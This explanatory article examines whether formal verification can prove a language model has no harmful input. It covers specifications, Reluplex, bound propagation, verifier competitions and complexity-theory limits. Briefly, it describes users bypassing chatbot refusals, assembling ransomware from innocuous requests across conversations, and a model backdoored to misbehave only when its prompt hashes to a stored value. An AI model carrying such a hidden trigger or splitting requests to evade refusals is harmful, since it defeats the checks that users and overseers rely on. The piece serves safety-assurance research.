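# Can internal analysis certify that no harmful input exists for a language model?

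## What such a certificate would have to say

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but users keep finding prompts that get past the refusals. Testing before release catches some of these prompts but gives no assurance about the rest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that users circumvented ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through several months of detailed evaluation.

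A certificate would be a checkable proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Here, the property is that no prompt leads the model to harmful output. Testing cannot establish this because nobody can try every prompt, so the proof would have to draw on the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the computation they define. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, already provides such proofs for some software and for small neural networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification can give a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but that current methods cannot support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. How far off such an assurance is depends a good deal on exactly what the proof must establish.

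### The claim as a formula

For ordinary neural networks the claim has a standard form. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For an image classifier, X might contain every picture within a small distance of one photograph, and Y every output that assigns the same label. A language model needs a slightly different formula, because its output is text and usually involves chance. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, supply the pieces for a single fixed prompt. Extended to a whole set of prompts, the claim reads:

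> For every x in X: Pr[ H(x, M(x)) = 1 ] ≤ ε

Here x is a prompt, M(x) is the model M's reply, and H is a rule that returns 1 for harmful text and 0 otherwise. The number ε is the highest probability of harm that the claim allows. A harmful input is a prompt for which the inequality fails. Together, X and H form the specification, which defines precisely which inputs the claim covers and which outputs count as harmful.

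M covers more than the weights. The network reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its context window limits how many it can read at once. Given a sequence that fits in the window, it returns the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. A decoding rule then uses these probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a proof for one decoding rule may not hold for another. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to the same prompt from the same model, they saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

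M must also include the arithmetic, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which comes to 0 in a common number format when the machine rounds down, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. They used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular combinations of hardware and software. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. A proof about the idealised network is therefore weaker than a proof about the network a company actually runs.

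Under plain sampling, the claim with ε = 0 is false for every prompt if H marks even one possible answer as harmful regardless of the prompt. The last step of a standard language model, the softmax function, converts scores into probabilities that are never zero in exact arithmetic, so every string of tokens has some chance of appearing after every prompt. The claim can hold with ε = 0 only under a decoding rule that discards unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding, the extreme case, gives each prompt exactly one answer, so the probability of harm is either 0 or 1.

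When a model samples its answers, the claim has to allow a positive probability ε of a harmful one, and how small ε should be depends on how many times people can try. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, an attacker who sends it a million times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting one. A proof also has to account for answers that almost never occur, and *BEAVER* (2025) notes that sampling seldom reaches this part of the output distribution.

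### How many inputs there are

In the strongest form of the claim, X contains every sequence of tokens that fits in the context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, which is roughly a paragraph of English. A machine that tested a billion billion prompts a second would get through about 3 × 10^35 of them in ten billion years.

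*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a table of transitions from each possible context to the contexts that one more token can produce. The paper estimates that the table for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 10^9632 non-zero entries. GPT-3's training text contained 5 × 10^11 tokens, so training covered only a tiny fraction of the possible contexts.

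One way to shrink X is to leave out gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible contexts at about T·b^(K−1), where T is the size of the vocabulary, K is the length of the context and b is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next at each point. If b were 10, the 10^500 prompts would fall to 10^104, which is still far too many to test exhaustively. Attackers can also type gibberish, and some successful attacks consist of strings no ordinary user would write, so a proof over this smaller X would not cover them. Progressively tighter restrictions limit X to all small variations on one prompt, a fixed list of prompts, or a single prompt. Each makes the proof easier but leaves more of the model's possible inputs outside it.

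These numbers are large but finite. Zekri and colleagues stress that a limited vocabulary and a limited window make all possible inputs and outputs enumerable. In principle, a program could therefore take each prompt in turn, build the tree of all answers up to the maximum length, apply H to every answer, add up the probabilities of the harmful ones and compare the sum with ε. It would always finish with a correct result. The question is thus decidable in the sense of computability theory, and the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation. If answers are also 100 tokens long, the program would have to examine 10^1000 pairs of prompt and answer. That count depends only on the vocabulary and the lengths, while the size of the model affects only how much computation each step takes.

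This argument depends on two conditions. The first is that lengths are bounded. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study a model that could produce every finite string. They show that a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. No such algorithm exists for a policy such as "no program that would ever perform a harmful action". But if outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden set is finite, so an exact filter exists for any policy. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) also accept in *LLM Censorship* that their undecidability result does not strictly apply to machines with bounded inputs and memory.

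The second condition is that H is a procedure someone can run. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can take any length limit and produce the exact filter for it. A correct finite list of forbidden outputs exists for each limit, but there is no general method for writing it down. Enumeration can therefore certify a model only against a definition of harm that a computer can evaluate.

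A huge X does not rule out a short proof either. Consider a program that ignores its prompt and always prints the same polite refusal. If H returns 0 for that sentence after every prompt, the claim holds for every x with ε = 0, and the proof takes one line. Mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many numbers in the same way, by finding a reason that covers all of them at once. This is harder for a real language model because its answers depend on the prompt in complicated ways, and that dependence is what makes it useful. The hardness theorems of complexity theory are relevant to whether some cleverer method can avoid most of the enumeration for such a model.

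The refusing program also shows that the formula doesn't require the model to be useful. A fuller claim would add that, on a stated set of legitimate prompts, the model gives a helpful answer with at least a stated probability. Amer and colleagues would also count some refusals as safety failures, since withholding a warning or a remedy can cause harm.

### What counts as harm

H is the hardest part of the formula to write. Nazeri and colleagues list three forms it can take in practice: a list of banned words, a trained classifier, or a human moderator. Any of these works for their method, which only needs a verdict on each answer it examines. A proof about all answers needs the rule itself in mathematical form, which excludes the human moderator. A word list is easy to reason about but misses most of what people mean by harm. A classifier makes errors, and using one changes the certified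 property to "no output that this classifier would flag".

H in the formula takes both the prompt and the answer because the same answer can be harmful after one prompt and harmless after another. Suppose H looked only at the answer and marked a recipe for a nerve agent as harmful. Any model that can copy text would then have a harmful input, because a user could paste in the recipe and ask the model to repeat it. The claim that no harmful input exists would be false, even though the user had learned nothing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, handles most such cases by allowing restricted content, such as hazardous information, only in specific cases where the model transforms text that the user supplied. This exception also needs a limit, because someone could paste in a recipe full of mistakes and ask for a corrected copy.

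Under OpenAI's rules, disallowed content is still disallowed when the model writes it backwards, in cipher or in another language. A formal H would therefore have to cover harmful text in every encoding that a reader might know how to undo.

Whether a model should answer also depends on how the request is framed. OpenAI wants its models to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting but to help a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for, while conceding that a thief could use the second answer. The facts in the two answers may largely overlap, and the difference lies in the purpose of the person asking. As OpenAI notes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model rarely knows a user's full situation, intent or later use of an answer. The company says the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends on context and value judgements, and it doubts that everything important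 about behaviour will reduce to explicit rules, whereas a proof can only be about an explicit rule.

Answers that are harmless individually can also cause harm when combined. Glukhov and colleagues use the example of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Its component functions have innocent uses, and a user could request each in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards. The formula could hold for every prompt and the user could still obtain ransomware. To cover this case, x would have to stand for a series of conversations, and H would have to judge all the answers together. For k prompts of 100 tokens each, the number of inputs rises from 10^500 to 10^(500k).

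A certificate could instead define harm by an output's effects in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They note that making this rule precise requires a world model as well as formal definitions of harm and causation, which are both hard to formalise in general. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the certificate holds only relative to that description. Such a description would be very hard to write for a chatbot, whose readers may do anything with what they read. Narrow definitions, such as "the output never contains this string", are far easier to certify but correspondingly less informative.

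### How strong a guarantee can be

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a claim like the one above. It can report that the property holds, that some input violates it, or that the answer is unknown. A verifier is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time, which *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes as a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A verifier that always reports "unknown" is sound but useless. Checking every prompt and answer is sound and complete but would never finish in practice. A search for attacks that declares the model safe when it finds none is unsound, however thorough it is.

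The formula is a worst-case guarantee because it covers every input in X, including any that an adversary might pick. An average-case estimate replaces "for every x" with an average over prompts drawn from some distribution, such as last month's traffic. This is a much weaker claim, because an average harm probability of one in a billion is compatible with a prompt that produces harm every time, provided ordinary users almost never type it. Amer and colleagues show that if a fraction α of uses come from an attacker who succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least α·σ·λ, however low the average error rate. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes the same mismatch between safety, which requires claims such as "a model will never lie", and machine learning, which normally deals with expected values over a distribution.

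Some forms of assurance are weaker than a proof for every input but stronger than a measured average. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation as a quantitative guarantee. Where no proof is available, they also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as computation increases. That estimate may be off by an unknown amount when someone has to decide whether to release the model.

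Internal analysis is white-box, meaning it uses a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Many researchers describe activations in terms of features, patterns that each stand for one concept, such as a particular city or a line of computer code. They often treat a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. Networks seem to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up traces of others, which makes the inside of a model hard to interpret. Olah suggests that researchers might one day enumerate a complete set of features instead of prompts, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

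Two results can both be called "verified safety" and have almost nothing in common. Amer and colleagues ask anyone who offers an assurance to identify the policy, the outputs or actions it covers and the assumptions behind it, and to separate proved properties from measured reliability. For language models, this means asking which inputs the claim covers, what counts as harm, how strong the guarantee is, and what resources are needed to obtain it, especially as models grow.

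## Exact verification of small networks: the aircraft collision-avoidance case

Some neural networks already have proofs that cover every input in a large set, and the best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, the system advises whether to turn and how sharply. Its logic was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement.

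Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept continuous measurements, so untested situations always remain between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead proved that several properties hold for all inputs in stated ranges.

### What the proofs establish

Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the intruder's direction, its heading, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft. It has about 13,000 parameters and a total of 300 units in six hidden layers. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn, and strong right turn. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system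 uses.

One property concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. The score for "clear of conflict" should then stay below a threshold:

> For every x with ρ ≥ r, v_own ≥ a and v_int ≤ b: y_COC(x) ≤ c

Here r, a, b and c are fixed numbers. X is a box of input ranges, H is a simple test on one output, and ε is 0 because the network is deterministic. Another property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, which means y_COC is never the lowest of the five scores.

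Engineers can write down such properties because every input and output has a physical meaning. But the proofs cover only the network's advice. Whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on the sensors, the flight dynamics and what the intruder aircraft does.

### How Reluplex works

Each hidden unit adds up its inputs using fixed weights and then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If the sum is positive, the unit is active and passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the unit is inactive and returns 0. Both cases are linear, so once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network reduces to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then efficiently determine whether any input satisfies them.

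With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting lazily, which means that it chooses a unit's case only when it has to:

1. It assumes that the property is false and writes the network, the input ranges and the violation as one system of constraints.
2. It gives every variable a tentative value, with separate variables for what each ReLU receives and what it returns. Simplex steps then repair any variable that lies outside its range.
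3. Where the two values of a ReLU don't match, it adjusts one of them. This may push other variables out of range, so the repairs continue.
4. If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem and examines the active and inactive cases separately.
5. Values that satisfy all the constraints are a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). Reluplex searches for a v between 0 and 1 that produces an output of at least 0.5, starting with all values at 0. It first raises the output to 0.5 by setting the first ReLU's output to 0.5, although that ReLU's input is still 0. It then raises the input to 0.5, which makes v 0.5 as well. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and returns 0, so all the constraints are satisfied and the search ends without splitting on either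 ReLU.

Reluplex also tracks the range of each variable. A ReLU whose input can only be positive is active, so it needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often had to split only about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, because the ranges then determined whether the rest were active or inactive.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. They were tested on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question, and the best of them solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one question.

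The real properties took longer. For the property about a distant, slow intruder, Reluplex completed the proof for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds in total, or about 2.7 hours each on average, and required about 1.5 million splits. Two properties about an intruder straight ahead took about 11 minutes and 5 minutes per network. One property of a single network took 50 hours.

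Some properties turned out to be false. Reluplex found that 35 networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder was distant and slow. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, and this behaviour was judged acceptable on further examination, so the fault lay in the specification.

The proofs also have a numerical weakness. Reluplex uses rounded floating-point arithmetic, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error and rebuilds its equations when the error grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

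### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Most of today's leading verifiers start by calculating bounds on the output, and split into cases only if the bounds are inconclusive. For example, both steps help in proving that y ≤ 1.5, where y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) and x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1.

Interval bound propagation starts from the input ranges and bounds the output of each operation in turn. Both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns something between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both ReLUs to return 1 at once, even though x2 − x1 is negative whenever x1 − x2 is positive.

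Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 restores the lost connection. If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU returns 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 ≤ x2, the first ReLU returns 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 and the claim follows. No smaller bound is possible, because y = 1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

Linear bounds can sometimes do the same without a split. For any u between −1 and 1, ReLU(u) is at most (u + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, which simplifies to y ≤ 1. This works because the method passes formulas in x1 and x2 through the network, while interval propagation passes only numbers. The bound is still loose for some inputs, such as when x1 = x2, where y is 0 but the bound is 1. In deep networks, such gaps tend to build up from layer to layer.

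Branch-and-bound combines these steps. The verifier bounds the output over the whole input set and stops if the bounds prove the property. If they don't, it divides the set, either by cutting an input range in two or fixing a ReLU as active or inactive, and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts it has proved and keeps dividing the rest, while a separate search looks for counterexamples. For ReLU networks the process is complete in principle, because the network is linear once every ReLU is fixed. But the number of parts can double with each round of splitting, and Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so we should expect some very slow cases.

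Verifiers can handle larger networks if they give up completeness. A verifier that only propagates bounds, and returns "unknown" when they are too loose, avoids the doubling of cases in exact verification. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) runs eight such methods on image networks with up to millions of neurons.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on standard problems and equally priced hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main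 track. Vibecheck came a close second. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five groups of problems. "Settled" means that it either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
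| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem. α,β-CROWN often took only about two seconds on problems that had taken Reluplex hours, although some of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

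The image problems mostly concern a much narrower property, local robustness, which means that small changes to one given picture do not change its label. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by up to 1/255 of its full range. A proof of local robustness covers only the given picture and those small variations of it.

The VGGNet16 result also needs care because, although the network is large, there were only 18 problems, and in some of them only a single pixel could change. Image classifiers with far fewer parameters can be harder to verify. When one of the organisers prepared a new set of problems, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness checks, even though each check was allowed 1,000 seconds and the networks had been trained to be provably robust.

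A verifier's verdict is also not yet a certificate that others can check. NeuralSAT, a highly ranked tool, gave 94 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than any rival. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which an attack succeeded, so a tool that wrongly declared everything safe would seldom be caught there. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal of having tools supply proofs for the properties they declare true.

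### Why attention loosens the bounds

The vision transformers in the table are more than a thousand times smaller than VGGNet16, yet over a third of their problems remained unsettled. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the designers had filtered out pictures that simple linear bounds could already handle. But they had also made the networks easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard component. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and attention is the part of a transformer that is hardest to verify.

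Attention lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every position, each a list of numbers. It multiplies one position's query by another's key, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score. Softmax, which also produces the token probabilities, turns the scores into weights for averaging the values.

The first difficulty is that attention multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network one factor in every product is a fixed weight. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, study linear bounds on such a product. If x can vary by a on either side of its midpoint and y by b, the average gap between xy and the best linear bound is a·b, so doubling both ranges quadruples the gap. Each attention score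 adds up many of these products, and the wider ranges that leave one layer enter the next.

Softmax causes a different problem, because every weight depends on all the scores. Suppose two scores are always equal and can take any value between −1 and 1. The true weights are always one half. A verifier that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for one score being 1 while the other is −1, which would give the higher-scoring position a weight of 0.88.

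*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs, with fixed coefficients, when the verifier keeps only the range of each score. The minimum always occurs when each score is at one end of its range. K scores have 2^K such combinations, but after sorting the coefficients, only K + 1 need checking. Because the minimum is exact, no method that uses the score ranges alone can give a tighter bound.

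The improvement can be large. For a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified test pictures that could be proved safe rose from 20 to 78 per cent. With all ten digits it rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. In synthetic tests the certified share was 18 per cent with 4 tokens, 5 per cent with 8, under 1 per cent with 16 and zero with 32 or more. The strongest attacks still left a slightly positive safety margin on average, which suggests that many of these cases were safe but the bounds were too loose to prove it. The softmax step was already exact, so further progress has to come from using information that the ranges discard, such as how the scores move together.

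Huang and colleagues bound the products using adjustable parameters, which they tune for each property much as one trains a network. They tested sentence-sentiment classifiers with at most three attention layers, and allowed changes to the embedding of one token, the list of numbers that represents that piece of text inside the network. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the average certified radius for a three-layer model rose from 0.130 to 0.142. It was 0.323 for a one-layer model, so certification still weakened considerably with depth. Each check of the three-layer model took up to 100 seconds.

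Work on larger language models has so far produced less than a full proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the next token predicted by GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, stays the same under tiny changes to the embeddings. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 allowed some wrong verdicts. A factor of 2 allowed none in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share certified at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54 to 40 per cent. Choosing the factor by testing does not make the method sound in the strict sense, because the error in a later case could exceed even the enlarged estimate.

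*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verifier to GPT-2 one layer at a time, to bound how far simplified replacements differ from the original layers. Treating layers separately keeps the bounds from getting looser from layer to layer, but they don't cover the model's final output.

### From one sentence to all prompts

Even a perfect proof of local robustness would cover very few prompts. Verifiers check continuous regions of inputs, which suits images because every point in the region is an image. A language model, however, looks up one embedding for each token, and almost all the points between these embeddings correspond to no token. If the certified region around a prompt is too small to contain any other token's embedding, the only real prompt inside it is the original one. Under greedy decoding, we would learn just as much about the model's behaviour on text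 by running it on that prompt.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They studied small classifiers that work on embeddings of whole sentences, and found that smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences with the same meaning. Drawing a box around a sentence and several of its rephrasings improved both measures.

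Such boxes can still contain sentences with the wrong meaning. In one of the study's examples, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model asked to rephrase this produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences fall in the same box, a proof that the classifier gives everything in the box the same label guarantees that it gets one of them wrong.

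The safeNLP problems in the table come from this line of research. They cover two classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one for medical queries. α,β-CROWN proved that 418 boxes were classified correctly throughout and found violations in 662. Those violations are points in the embedding space that may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover the separate, much larger language model that turns sentences into embeddings.

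Covering all prompts with many local proofs would not work either. Suppose a verifier could certify regions that each allowed 1,000 tokens at every position of a 100-token prompt. Each region would contain 10^300 prompts, so covering all 10^500 possible prompts would still take at least 10^200 regions. Dividing up the embedding space would require even more. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes, which is manageable. But GPT-2 represents each token by 768 numbers, so a 100-token prompt has 76,800 of them, and halving every range once gives about 10^23,119 boxes.

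A proof about all prompts would need another way to treat huge numbers of them together. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that verification is practical only when the input set can be described briefly, such as all strings that match a certain pattern. It also considers limiting how fast a model's output can change anywhere in the embedding space. Such a limit would hold for every input, but it measures distances between embeddings, while the claim is about text, and it overestimates the possible change by more with every layer. It would also stop attention from concentrating sharply on a few positions, and models need that sharp attention to carry out step-by-step procedures.

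### How far this is from a frontier model

Some open-weight language models now have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. If size were the only obstacle, faster hardware and better use of it might eventually close much of the gap. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) already uses techniques from large language model training to spread the computation over several processors.

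However, parameter counts leave out most of what makes verification hard. VGGNet16 has ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but its proofs cover only small changes to individual pictures, while the ACAS Xu proofs cover whole classes of encounters. The output also affects the difficulty, because an image classifier runs once and returns a label, so the property is a comparison between a few scores, whereas a language model runs once for every token. A proof about a language model would have to carry its bounds through all those runs, for every continuation the decoding rule allows.

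## What complexity theory rules out

Verifiers slow down badly on large networks, but someone might still invent a much faster algorithm. Complexity theory can give evidence that this is unlikely, by showing that a fast method for certifying networks would also solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve quickly for decades. Several theorems establish this for neural networks, and others suggest that harmful inputs are bound to exist. Each theorem depends on assumptions that a trained language model may not meet.

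### Logical formulas as networks

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, though nobody has proved it.

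Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in that proof. In their version, the problem is to decide whether any input within stated limits produces an output within stated limits. If the output limits describe harm, a "yes" answer means that a harmful input exists.

The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. One example with three clauses is:

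> (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

A network can compute this formula, with one input per variable and with 1 for true and 0 for false:

1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
2. "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
3. The network adds up the values of the clauses. The total is 3 exactly when all three clauses are true.
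4. An input could also be a fraction such as 0.4, so the network computes ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½ for each input a. The result is 0 only if a is 0 or 1.

We define an output as harmful if the total is 3 and every check in step 4 gives 0. The harmful inputs are then exactly the solutions of the formula, such as any input with B = C = 1. A verifier that proved there were no harmful inputs would also prove that the formula has no solution. The network is only slightly larger than the formula, so a fast verifier would be a fast algorithm for 3SAT. One of the gaps in the original proof was in step 4, where Katz and colleagues used a check that accepted every value between 0 and 1.

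The problem also belongs to NP. Listing which ReLUs are active is enough to prove that a bad input exists, because the remaining linear problem is quick to solve. The problem therefore becomes easy if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, since an algorithm can try every combination of active ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights can only be zero, one positive value or one negative value.

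A harmful input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but nothing so simple proves that a network is safe. Most theorists believe that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If they are right, then under any proof system some safe networks have no short proof of safety, and even unlimited time to search would not produce a usable certificate for them.

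### Transformers and the length of the text

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder accepts any text. These encoders read a text and accept or reject it instead of writing a continuation. If an encoder accepts exactly the texts that trigger harm, a proof that it accepts none certifies that no harmful input exists.

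No algorithm can settle this question for every encoder if arithmetic is exact and the text can be any length. The proof uses a puzzle with several types of square tile and rules about which types may lie side by side and which may lie one below the other. The goal is to fill a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, starting with one given tile and ending with another. The rows can represent successive states of a computer's memory, so an algorithm that solved all such puzzles could also tell whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

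If a text lists the tiles row by row, each tile's right-hand neighbour is the next symbol, and the tile below a tile in row r is r symbols later. An encoder can use attention to look up both positions, so it can check every rule and accept exactly the texts that solve the puzzle.

Real models have limits on length and precision, and the answer depends on which limits apply:

| Length of the text | Arithmetic | Does the encoder accept any text? |
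|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most n, where n counts towards the problem's size | Any computable | NP-complete |
| At most n, where only the digits of n count | Any computable | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP except that the proofs can be exponentially long. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no fast algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. For a language model with a given context window, the NP-complete row is the closest match. A limit of a million tokens takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but the prompt can be a million tokens long, and anyone who has a harmful prompt can show that it works by running the model on it.

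An encoder with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations. A very long text therefore contains stretches that can be removed without changing the result, so a search only needs to cover texts up to a certain, exponentially large length.

The hardness proofs use a simplified form of attention called hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position and splits it equally if there is a tie. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for softmax, which real models use. Most current language models are decoders, whose positions can't attend to later ones, so the theorems don't automatically apply to them.

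### The worst network and the trained one

These results apply to worst-case networks. An NP-complete problem can have many easy cases, and training might produce mainly those. Practical verifiers settle every ACAS Xu problem in the annual competition, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Complexity theory also describes how the required computation grows across an infinite family of problems. For one model with a fixed context window, the answer is a single yes or no, and these theorems give no lower bound on the computation needed to find it.

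The difficulty can still arise with ordinary trained weights, because the prompt can introduce it. Suppose a company puts fixed instructions before every user's message. The instructions contain a 3SAT formula and tell the model to print a certain word if the message gives a solution. If the model follows them reliably, some message produces the word exactly when the formula has a solution. A certifier that worked quickly for this model under any fixed instructions could therefore quickly solve every formula that fits in the context window. Certification over all prompts would be easy to settle in this example, because a user without those instructions could simply ask for the word. But companies often care about how a model behaves under particular instructions, and more capable models can follow harder ones.

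### Triggers behind a one-way function

Cryptography needs puzzles that are hard when drawn at random, not just in the worst case. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can take one of its outputs and find a preimage, which is an input that produces that output. Designers of cryptographic hash functions aim for this property.

A model might behave well except when the hash of its prompt equals one stored value. Someone could read the weights, understand the whole mechanism and still be unable to find a harmful prompt. Such a prompt almost certainly exists, because a 256-bit hash has about 10^77 possible values and there are 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens. The model is therefore almost certainly unsafe by the definition used here.

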